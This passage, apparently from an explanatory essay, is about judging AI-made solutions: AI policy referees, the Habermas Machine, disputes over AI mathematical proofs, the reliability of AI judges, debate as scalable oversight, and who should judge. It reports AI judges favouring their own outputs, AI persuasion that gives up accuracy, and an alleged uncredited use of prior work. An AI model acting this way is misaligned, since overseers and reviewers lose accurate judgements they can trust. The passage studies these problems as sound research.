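The votes are also weak evidence of what players thought was fair. In pilot studies, the best predictor of someone's vote was how much they had received under a rule relative to their starting coins. In Gabriel's terms, the votes measured preferences, which may have been largely self-interested. The stakes were small, with players earning at most £8 for about half an hour. Chance decided who was rich, whereas wealthy taxpayers often believe they earned their money. Players also didn't know which referees were human, and might have voted differently if they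 had. Koster and colleagues say that their results don't support government by AI, and that elected people should keep the decision to adopt a policy.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used a different standard. It describes a planner trained to hand out a shared resource so as to maximise the players' total return. Players could give some of the resource back or keep it all, and the planner encouraged them to keep contributing. This standard is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to an election, and it shares a weakness with cost-benefit analysis, because a total doesn't show how much each player received. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes. In all of this work, somebody has to choose what the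 system should maximise before it starts.

### Finding words that a group accepts

Voters can choose only between the options they are given. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to find a position that a divided group can share. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024).

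Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft a new one.

The studies' 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups' opinions often moved closer together. However, the human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the system can beat a professional mediator. The system also doesn't check facts. It could help the region's residents all agree on a statement about ambulances, but the statement might rest on a wrong forecast, or they might accept it because it is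 vague.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) looks at how such systems choose the winning statement. Suppose four of five people would rate statement A nine out of ten and the fifth would rate it one, while all five would rate statement B six. If the system weighs everyone equally, it picks A, which averages 7.4. If it counts only the most dissatisfied person's score, it picks B. Whoever programs the system has to choose between these rules, which is the same choice that divides the towns from the valley.

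The paper also points out that the model may misrepresent the views of people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to explain what they think. The result would favour those whose views the model represents most accurately. One remedy the paper suggests is to let participants correct the model's account of their views, which seems worth doing in any case.

Replacing the participants in a consultation with AI agents may lose some of its benefit. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped to divide an AI safety budget by three methods: discussing it directly with AI agents, having an agent represent them in a discussion among agents, and giving their views to a single AI system. People changed their views under all three, but more when they took part in the discussion than when an agent represented them. A change of mind isn't always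 an improvement, since people can talk each other into mistakes. But if the purpose of a consultation is for citizens to think a question through, sending an agent defeats part of that purpose, however accurately the agent reports their opinions.

### When understanding is part of the purpose

Mathematicians have raised a similar worry about AI-generated proofs. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, but many mathematicians say they also want to understand why a theorem is true.

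In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It began at a conference of about 60 people, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* quotes one of the drafters describing a long and arduous argument over a short text. The declaration says that proofs give understanding as well as certainty, and that doing mathematics develops the judgement people need to use results well and to think of good new questions. It suggests that mathematical societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made proofs.

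On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) posted a sharper statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier.

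The medallists argue that solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. AI systems can now produce solutions without the rest of that process, and the medallists warn in their letter that mass-producing them "could destroy fertile ground". Speed failed as a proxy for walking in a similar way when Karl Sims's creatures fell over, although a correct proof still proves the theorem.

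Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the letter, compares the AI's results to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. The article is sceptical of the letter and says it is hard to argue that extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, develops that view in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. If mathematics is partly the discovery of truths that hold whether or not anyone understands them, then a machine that finds more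 of them is welcome. His argument is most convincing for people who want to use a result. An engineer who needs to know that a control system will never become unstable can rely on a verified theorem without knowing why it holds.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to ranking understanding above solutions for everybody. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. But he agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail to solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with a case that he didn't know Euler had settled two centuries earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in sequences of powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

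Gowers's story suggests that people can learn from a problem that has already been solved. He needed a reason to spend happy hours on the problem. A child who can get the answer from a chatbot in a minute may not spend those hours, and a doctoral student can't usually earn a degree by rediscovering one of Euler's results.

There is also some evidence that people can learn from what machines find. On a July panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said that after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human mathematicians used ideas from the solution to settle another well-known question, the sum-product problem, within about a week. This is only one case, and experts had every reason to study it closely because it was famous. They are less likely to learn as much from hundreds of manuscripts that even specialists find unintelligible.

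Both sides therefore agree that a proof nobody understands lacks something valuable. They disagree about whether large numbers of such proofs will reduce or increase human understanding. That is a question of fact, and nobody has the evidence to answer it yet. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that nearly 8,000 mathematicians have endorsed the letter, which is good evidence of what mathematicians care about but much weaker evidence of what will happen. M. Levent Doğan, who also responds in Proofs and Prompts, adds that long before AI systems began to produce proofs, universities were rewarding people for the number of papers they published. If he is right, a mathematics department that wants to protect understanding could start by changing how it hires.

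The same kind of loss can occur in other work. A hospital that lets software read all its routine scans may get more accurate readings, but in ten years it may have no radiologists who learned to handle difficult scans by reading routine ones. A reviewer can look for such losses by asking the people who do the work now what they get out of it apart from the result.

### Judging before the effects appear

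Mathematics departments may have reorganised around AI proofs before anyone knows how those proofs have affected today's students. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

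CFC refrigerants are a good example. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. They worked very well, were lawful, and were safer for the people who owned the refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. By then factories all over the world were using them, and governments didn't agree to cut production until 1987. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so much of what people released before the warning is still there.

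The dilemma is a reason to pay for being able to reverse a solution. Suppose a city thinks a new way of treating water has an 80 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth £100 million and a 20 per cent chance of doing £300 million of permanent damage.

- If the city adopts it now, the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = £20 million.
- If a £10 million trial would reveal which outcome to expect, the city can adopt the process only if it is good. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = £70 million.
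- If the city could instead undo a bad outcome at a total loss of £30 million, adopting it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = £74 million.

The trial's benefits far outweigh its drawbacks when the damage is permanent, but if the city can undo the damage, it does slightly better by going ahead at once and watching closely.

The calculation assumes that a trial would reveal the harm, but Collingridge argued that it often won't. Testing a refrigerator in a kitchen could not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer. For harms that appear only after decades or at a large scale, it is safer to choose a solution that people can later change or abandon, even if it performs a little worse at first.

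People can also use the dilemma as an excuse for delay. When American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, public health experts warned almost immediately that it could poison people. The companies kept selling leaded petrol, and the last country to use it in cars did not stop until 2021. The early evidence was incomplete, but it was enough to justify looking for another additive while switching was still cheap.

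Anyone who adopts a solution on trial should decide beforehand what result would make them stop, and choose one they can detect in time. The ambulance region should track response times, which would show within weeks, while the old station still had a crew, whether the valley was waiting longer than the plan had promised. It shouldn't wait for deaths in the valley to rise. In a population of 20,000, perhaps 200 people die in an ordinary year, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 14, so two extra deaths wouldn't be noticeable.

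## How far AI systems can act as judges

Most of the judgements described so far take up an expert's time, and AI systems produce candidates much faster than experts can read them. Kong and colleagues mention one system that wrote 100 research papers in 228 hours and another that writes papers for about $15 each. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of short research ideas.

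Many research teams therefore use an *AI judge*, a model that scores or compares outputs. It is cheap and can judge thousands of outputs in the time a person needs to judge a few. Some idea-generating systems also use an AI judge to filter their own ideas, so a poor judge can discard a good idea before any person sees it.

### How an AI judge works

The simplest method is absolute scoring, in which the model reads one candidate and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The scores tend to bunch together. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to score novelty from 1 to 5 rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and sometimes gave nearly every sample the same score.

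Pairwise comparison avoids this by having the model choose the better of two candidates. The choice can depend on which candidate the model reads first, so Sternlicht and colleagues ran each pair three times in each order. The idea that won more of the six runs won the pair, and an even split counted as a tie. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of 100 candidates this way would take nearly 30,000 runs, so people with large batches often use some kind of tournament.

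A rubric has the judge score several criteria separately. Lu and colleagues got their best results from a rubric combined with an instruction to write out strengths and weaknesses before scoring. But the separate scores may all reflect one overall opinion. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked for ratings of how original engineering ideas were, and also of how clever, uncommon and far from everyday ideas they were. Among people with science or engineering degrees, the correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. Two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, rated originality more accurately after seeing scored examples, but their other ratings then correlated with originality at up to 0.99, a level at which the extra ratings add almost no information.

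The fourth method gives the judge related papers to read first. Zhang and colleagues report that the procedure described earlier, which compares an idea with its ten closest papers, agreed with experts on 81 per cent of 32 ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues tried the same procedure on a larger set of ideas, their cheapest plain prompt did better. Extra reading can also mislead a judge. One model correctly called an idea novel for joining two concepts, but after reading papers that each described one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as a mere combination. Joining familiar ideas is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

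### Consistent is not the same as accurate

An AI judge can be consistently wrong, like a kitchen scale that always reads 40 grams too heavy. When researchers call a judge "reliable", readers need to know whether the researchers compared its verdicts with each other or with the right answer.

The best evidence in favour of AI judges comes from *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 short works by professionals in creative industries: ten drawings made from a fixed set of shapes, ten ways of getting from the number 27 to the number 6, and ten stories that had to include certain words. Four people with experience in creative fields had scored each work from 1 to 10. ChatGPT 5.2 then scored every work 20 times, each time in a new session.

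Addis and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as raters' scores rise and fall together.

| | Drawings | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency among the four people | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency among ChatGPT's 20 runs | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation between ChatGPT's average and the people's | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Alpha rises with the number of raters, which favours ChatGPT here, but alpha was also above 0.90 for any four of its runs. When the researchers replaced one of the four people with ChatGPT, the panel's consistency stayed between 0.73 and 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the original panel. On this measure, ChatGPT is about as consistent with the other raters as another person would be.

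The last row of the table is less encouraging. ChatGPT gave one story a 4 in all 20 runs, which put it ninth out of ten, but the people gave it an average of 7 and ranked it joint second. ChatGPT also ranked a mathematical answer third, while the people ranked it last. Some of this disagreement arises because the people also disagreed with each other. If their average score has a reliability of 0.63, even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to correlate with it at only about √0.63, or 0.79. ChatGPT's 0.55 is well below that, but with only ten stories the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

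Lu and colleagues found much less consistency. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 20 solutions to practical problems three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times on only eight (40 per cent). More than half of those eight verdicts were wrong. If the verdict was a choice between two answers, tossing a coin would have given three matching verdicts on about five of the 20.

The two studies used different models, but their different ways of collecting judgements probably matter too. ChatGPT saw ten works at once and could score them relative to one another. Also, a score that varies between 5 and 6 barely affects alpha, but it reverses a yes-or-no verdict if the pass mark lies in between.

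Repeating the same prompt can also hide how much a model's answer depends on the wording. Sternlicht and colleagues had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic compare pairs of research ideas. One idea in each pair came from a paper whose originality most of its reviewers had praised and none had disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced the other when asked simply for a novel idea. In one prompt, the researchers told the models that conference reviewers had found one of the ideas novel, and asked which. In another, they asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower, at below 50 per cent, and its verdict changed on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. When two verdicts on the same pair conflict, one of them must be wrong, whether or not the reviewers were right.

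### Weak proposals that models approve

To avoid wasted experiments, a research team needs a judge that can spot a bad plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 1,099 research plans could properly test its hypothesis. The plans came from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had scored 641 of the papers high for soundness and 458 low. Each model judged the plans twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict one that told it to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

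| Model | Weak plans approved, ordinary prompt | Sound plans approved, ordinary prompt | Weak plans approved, strict prompt | Sound plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 61% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 | 74% | 92% | 20% | 36% |

With the ordinary prompt, an average model's approval means very little. About 63 per cent of the plans it approved were sound, compared with 58 per cent of all plans. With the strict prompt, that share rose to about 72 per cent, but the average model also rejected about 409 of the 641 sound plans. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models with the ordinary prompt but useless with the strict one, because it rejected every plan. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with the strict prompt, and about 77 per cent of the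 plans it approved were sound.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the reviewers had read the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65 per cent of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so some of those verdicts are probably wrong too.

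### Ideas that merely sound new

*HindSight* compared an AI judge's scores for research ideas with whether similar papers were later published. The model Llama 3.3 70B generated 200 ideas about AI, half after reading related papers and half without. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same average score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but 81 per cent of the first group resembled a later paper, compared with 42 per cent of the second. One idea that the judge scored 8 out of 10, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems, was so broad that it matched no later paper.

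In the group that had read papers, ideas with higher novelty ratings did slightly worse on *HindSight*'s measure of later success (a correlation of −0.29). In the other group, the correlation was close enough to zero to be chance. The negative correlation is only weak evidence that the judge overrated ideas that merely sounded novel. The measure gives no credit to ideas that nobody else published, so even a perfect judge of novelty might produce a negative correlation. That explanation is less convincing for the ratings of expected impact, which also correlated negatively with later success (−0.22), because the measure is based partly on citations.

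Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from a set of machine-learning competitions, where AI ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its performance. The ratings were no help in predicting which methods would work, though they may still have been accurate, since a novel method can fail.

Sternlicht and colleagues have more direct evidence of mistakes about novelty. They gave their professor 25 pairs of ideas that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged wrongly and five it had judged correctly, without saying where any idea came from. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the AI-generated ideas novel. This is one person's opinion, and the researchers mostly picked pairs the model had got wrong, so we can't infer from it how often the model fails. But the professor's choices make it unlikely that the model was right and the labels were wrong.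 The same model did much better when it judged ideas one at a time, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so AI judges can sometimes recognise an unoriginal idea.

### When the judge shares the generator's blind spots

A language model tends to write what its training makes plausible. A second model trained on much the same text will tend to rate the same things as plausible, so it may miss the first model's mistakes. That may be why the AI systems that checked Meta's Lean textbooks missed errors that people found by reading the files.

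In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

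Nine of the 12 models in *SoundnessBench*, from six developers, approved more than 70 per cent of the weak plans. That alone doesn't prove the models share blind spots, since two lenient judges may approve different weak plans, but at these rates several models must have approved many of the same ones. Approval from three models is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is sound than it appears.

### Making an AI judge more trustworthy

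The easiest precaution is to judge a candidate with a different model from the one that produced it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. A different model should have less of this bias, but it may still share other errors with the generator. In *HindSight*, the judge and generator came from different companies, and the judge still couldn't distinguish the two groups of ideas.

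It also helps to hide who or what produced each candidate and any hint of what other people thought of it. Writing style can reveal the author even when names are removed, so the candidates should all be in the same format. Hiding authorship removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make up for a model's poor judgement. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a plan with the same layout, and changing the prompt still changed the verdicts, in some cases more than two-thirds of them.

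The most useful precaution is to calibrate the judge on cases where the outcome is known. A company could collect 50 past proposals that failed and 50 that succeeded, run the judge on all of them with several reasonable prompts, and count both kinds of error. It should hold back some cases to test whichever prompt it chooses. Even then, the error rates will be rough. If the judge approves ten of 50 failed proposals, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent.

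The known cases need to resemble the ones the judge will face. When Sternlicht and colleagues switched between the two prompts described above, accuracy on pairs of human ideas changed by about 7 points for GPT-5.4 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. When AI-generated ideas were included, GPT-5.4's accuracy changed more than Claude Opus 4.6's. Zhang and colleagues add that calibration covers only the property tested. A judge that agrees with experts about how well a survey is organised may still be bad at checking its citations.

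The judge's training data must also exclude the outcomes, or its verdicts may reflect recall instead of judgement. The same problem affects models that generate ideas. *HindSight* counted papers published from June 2023 onwards as the future, but its idea-generating model had training data up to December 2023. One of the ideas it counted as a success resembled IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023 that may have appeared in the model's training data.

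### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could follow the argument without having to find the flaw alone.

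The most encouraging results come from questions about short stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. AI judges weaker than the debaters chose it 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without one.

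Much of that gain could come simply from the judges hearing about a story they hadn't read. Julian Michael and colleagues controlled for this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by comparing debate with advice from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing the adviser, though the debaters were people rather than AI systems.

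Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI debates on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat a single adviser on all of them when the adviser's side was assigned at random. But compared with letting the AI judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

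All these experiments used questions with known answers, and in the story experiments a passage in the text often settled the question. Some questions about a candidate solution can be settled the same way. If one debater says an idea is new and the other produces a 2019 paper that describes it, the judge can read the paper. But neither debater knows whether an untested pump will last ten years. Debate also can't reveal a flaw that both debaters have missed, and a human judge may side with whichever debater argues better. For now, debate seems most useful for collecting specific objections that somebody can then check.

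### What to delegate

AI systems are already useful for finding sources and possible errors, such as the old solutions to Erdős problems and the missing derivative in the Navier–Stokes files, because a person can check what they find. Confirming an error can be slow, but the person knows where to look. Kong and colleagues also conclude that AI is strongest on tasks that draw on retrieved sources and can be checked externally, and weakest on novelty and scientific judgement.

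A model's report that it found no similar work is much less useful than a reported match, since models often failed to trace Gupta and Pruthi's disguised papers. A reviewer can act on a match after opening the matching paper, but can't act on a report that nothing similar was found.

On this evidence, people can't yet rely on an AI judge alone to decide that an idea is new or a plan is sound, or to choose between close finalists. Newer models may do better, but not automatically. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited web searches, it scored 11 points below the older Claude Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much.

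Addis and colleagues suggest using AI for early screening and leaving people to decide where context and accountability matter. In *SoundnessBench*, the average model with the ordinary prompt would have rejected 119 weak plans and 53 sound ones, leaving people about 16 per cent fewer plans to read. An organisation with far too much to read might accept that. But the good ideas it loses may have something in common. In *HindSight*, 23 of the 100 ideas from the group that had read papers did well on later success but got below-average marks from the judge, and they tended to be specific, technical and unexciting. People should therefore read a random sample of what the judge rejects. If a sample of 40 contains several good proposals, the organisation should go back through the rest of the rejected pile.

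## Which people should judge, and with what authority

Keeping people in charge of a decision leaves open which people should make it. The engineer who built a system, a professor, a manager, a voter and a judge could look at the same candidate solution and reach different verdicts, because they know and want different things. They also differ in *authority*, meaning the right to have others act on their verdict.

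| Judge | Case for asking them | Likely bias | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows how the system produced the candidate and how often it failed | Profits from a good verdict | Owns the system and decides what to release |
| Domain experts | Can spot errors and recognise earlier work | May mark down ideas that don't fit their field | Training, and the trust of colleagues |
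| Managers | Know the budget and what their staff can do | May misjudge ideas unlike those they have handled | The organisation gives them control of money and staff |
| The public | Pays for many solutions and lives with the results | May go by what is familiar or easy to follow | Votes |
| The people affected | Know local conditions and bear the harm | May weigh their own losses above larger gains elsewhere | Rights over their own bodies, homes and property |
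| Regulators and courts | Can demand evidence and enforce a decision | Often get more blame for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed | Statute |

Knowledge and authority often belong to different people. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help, but she is not allowed to operate on a competent adult who refuses it. A minister may have the legal power to approve a bridge that engineers expect to collapse.

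The developer has the most obvious conflict of interest. Scientific American describes one of ten mathematical results that OpenAI published, an improved estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. The proof depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. A researcher named Miller, who had published the argument with a collaborator in 2016, accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. An outside specialist might well have recognised the argument before publication.

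### Experts, managers and novel ideas

In a real competition for medical research grants, expert reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own specialty. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues report this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, and measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that no earlier paper had combined.

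Novel proposals may have partly deserved their lower scores, since unusual projects may fail more often, and the study compared scores, not results. Reviewers' harshness towards topics they knew well is easier to explain, because specialists can see more of what might go wrong. Either way, an organisation shouldn't compare specialists' scores for one proposal with outsiders' scores for another. It would do better to have the same mixed panel read both.

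*Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016) reports that circus managers were worse than people who created acts at predicting how well other people's novel acts would do with audiences. Justin Berg compared predictions by 339 circus professionals with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. Creators were no better than managers at predicting the success of their own acts, and their advantage with other people's acts shrank if a poor idea of theirs had once been a hit. A laboratory experiment suggested that creators predicted better because they were used to producing ideas as well as judging them.

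Berg's results support asking people who make similar things but had no part in making the one being judged. The results apply best where success means pleasing an audience. They apply less well to a mathematical proof, which can be wrong even if mathematicians all like it.

### What an "AI-made" label does

Judges also react to who they think made a thing. For *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures, each labelled at random as the work of a person or of an AI. People rated the pictures labelled as AI work lower for beauty, profundity and worth.

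The effect is sometimes a preference for human work rather than a dislike of machines. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023) that telling readers a person had written an advertising or campaign text raised its ratings, while telling them AI had been involved left ratings about the same. Even with the labels, readers preferred the AI's texts on average.

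People's ratings of a poem can depend on who they think wrote it as well as on the poem itself. *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, 2024) compared poems by ten famous poets with imitations by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In the first experiment, 1,634 people guessed which poems humans had written and were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, another 696 people rated the AI's poems higher overall, but gave any poem lower ratings if they believed an AI had written it.

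Porter and Machery think the imitations won because they were easier to understand. Most of the readers were not poetry experts, and some may have mistaken difficult poems for incoherent ones. These readers are the right judges of verses for greetings cards, but their preferences are much weaker evidence of which poems are worth rereading many times.

A panel can limit the effect of labels by recording its scores before it learns who or what produced each solution. Knowing the origin may then help the panel look for faults.

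### When the system argues its own case

An AI system can also write the argument for its own proposal. A preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study of political conversations by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

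Neither study involved a panel reviewing a design, and an engineer who can recalculate a pump's power is probably harder to persuade than someone deciding whether to donate. Residents considering the ambulance plan are more like the people in these studies, because few of them can check the forecast. If they hear only from the system, their approval may show little more than its skill at persuasion, so they should get a description of the plan from somebody with no stake in it and hear an equally well-prepared case against it.

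### How reviewers change the verdict

The standard reviewers apply can matter as much as the work. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three papers written by their system to a workshop at ICLR, the machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as promised.

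Yamada and colleagues, who included people from Sakana AI, then judged the same three papers by the standard of ICLR's main conference and thought none would pass. The accepted paper described a method that had not worked, and the workshop had specifically invited disappointing results, so its reviewers could reasonably accept a paper that the main conference would reject. One success in three attempts is also weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

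Reviewers applying the same standard disagree too. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 23 per cent of them. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on roughly 35 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

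Judges who know a problem well may expect more from a solution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

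The original researchers had already thought hard about what a convincing answer would need, which workshop reviewers with many papers to read usually haven't. The researchers may also have preferred their own approach. Because the two studies used different systems and different questions, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the reviewers. To find out, somebody would have to give the same AI-written papers to both kinds of judge.

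### How nine mathematicians came to advise OpenAI

In September 2026, mathematicians had to decide who should judge a company's results before most of them could see any. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September came with a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI models from both companies. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting from his and Alpöge's work without acknowledging it, which OpenAI denies. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* adds that he accused the company of pressing him not to credit Alpöge. According to Axios, the dispute made people wonder whether researchers could safely use a leading lab's tools on unpublished discoveries.

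Three days later the Fields medallists published their letter. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. They announced it on 21 September in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group.

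AGMAI has nine unpaid members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Its website, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, says that the group has no power to make decisions at any AI company. El Comercio reports that the group may give OpenAI unsolicited advice and publish it, but will not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress.

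Its urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release mathematical results produced by a model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, also dated 21 September, said that the model, which the company had begun training on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

The next day, Hairer explained why he had joined. He argued that if mathematicians refused to say how a company should release its results, they could hardly complain when it released them badly. The members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public, he wrote, apart from ordinary confidentiality. Still, he admitted that nine people couldn't represent a profession with such varied opinions, and that the labs could ignore them and would try to use their words for publicity.

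Jerome Buzzi replied beneath the post that a company interested in academic standards could easily have hired academics to explain them. He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organising themselves. Buzzi is probably right that OpenAI didn't need nine eminent people to teach it academic standards such as how to cite a paper. But a public group can publish a standard that everyone else can compare with what the company does, which a hired consultant usually can't.

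### What the group asked for, and what it got

AGMAI published that standard on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving more than 600 replies. AGMAI says a clear plurality supported the recommendations, but that may be less than a majority, and people who answer such a survey probably have stronger views than those who don't.

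AGMAI's advice depends on whether anybody understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody does, the company should release the result as soon as possible and improve the text as far as its models can. It should also pay for people to work out what the proof means, with mathematicians rather than the company directing that work.

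A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on the group's advice. This is how the release compares with it:

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, calling such tests important |
| Cite earlier ideas, and write each proof like an ordinary paper | Promised to improve citations and presentation in future releases |
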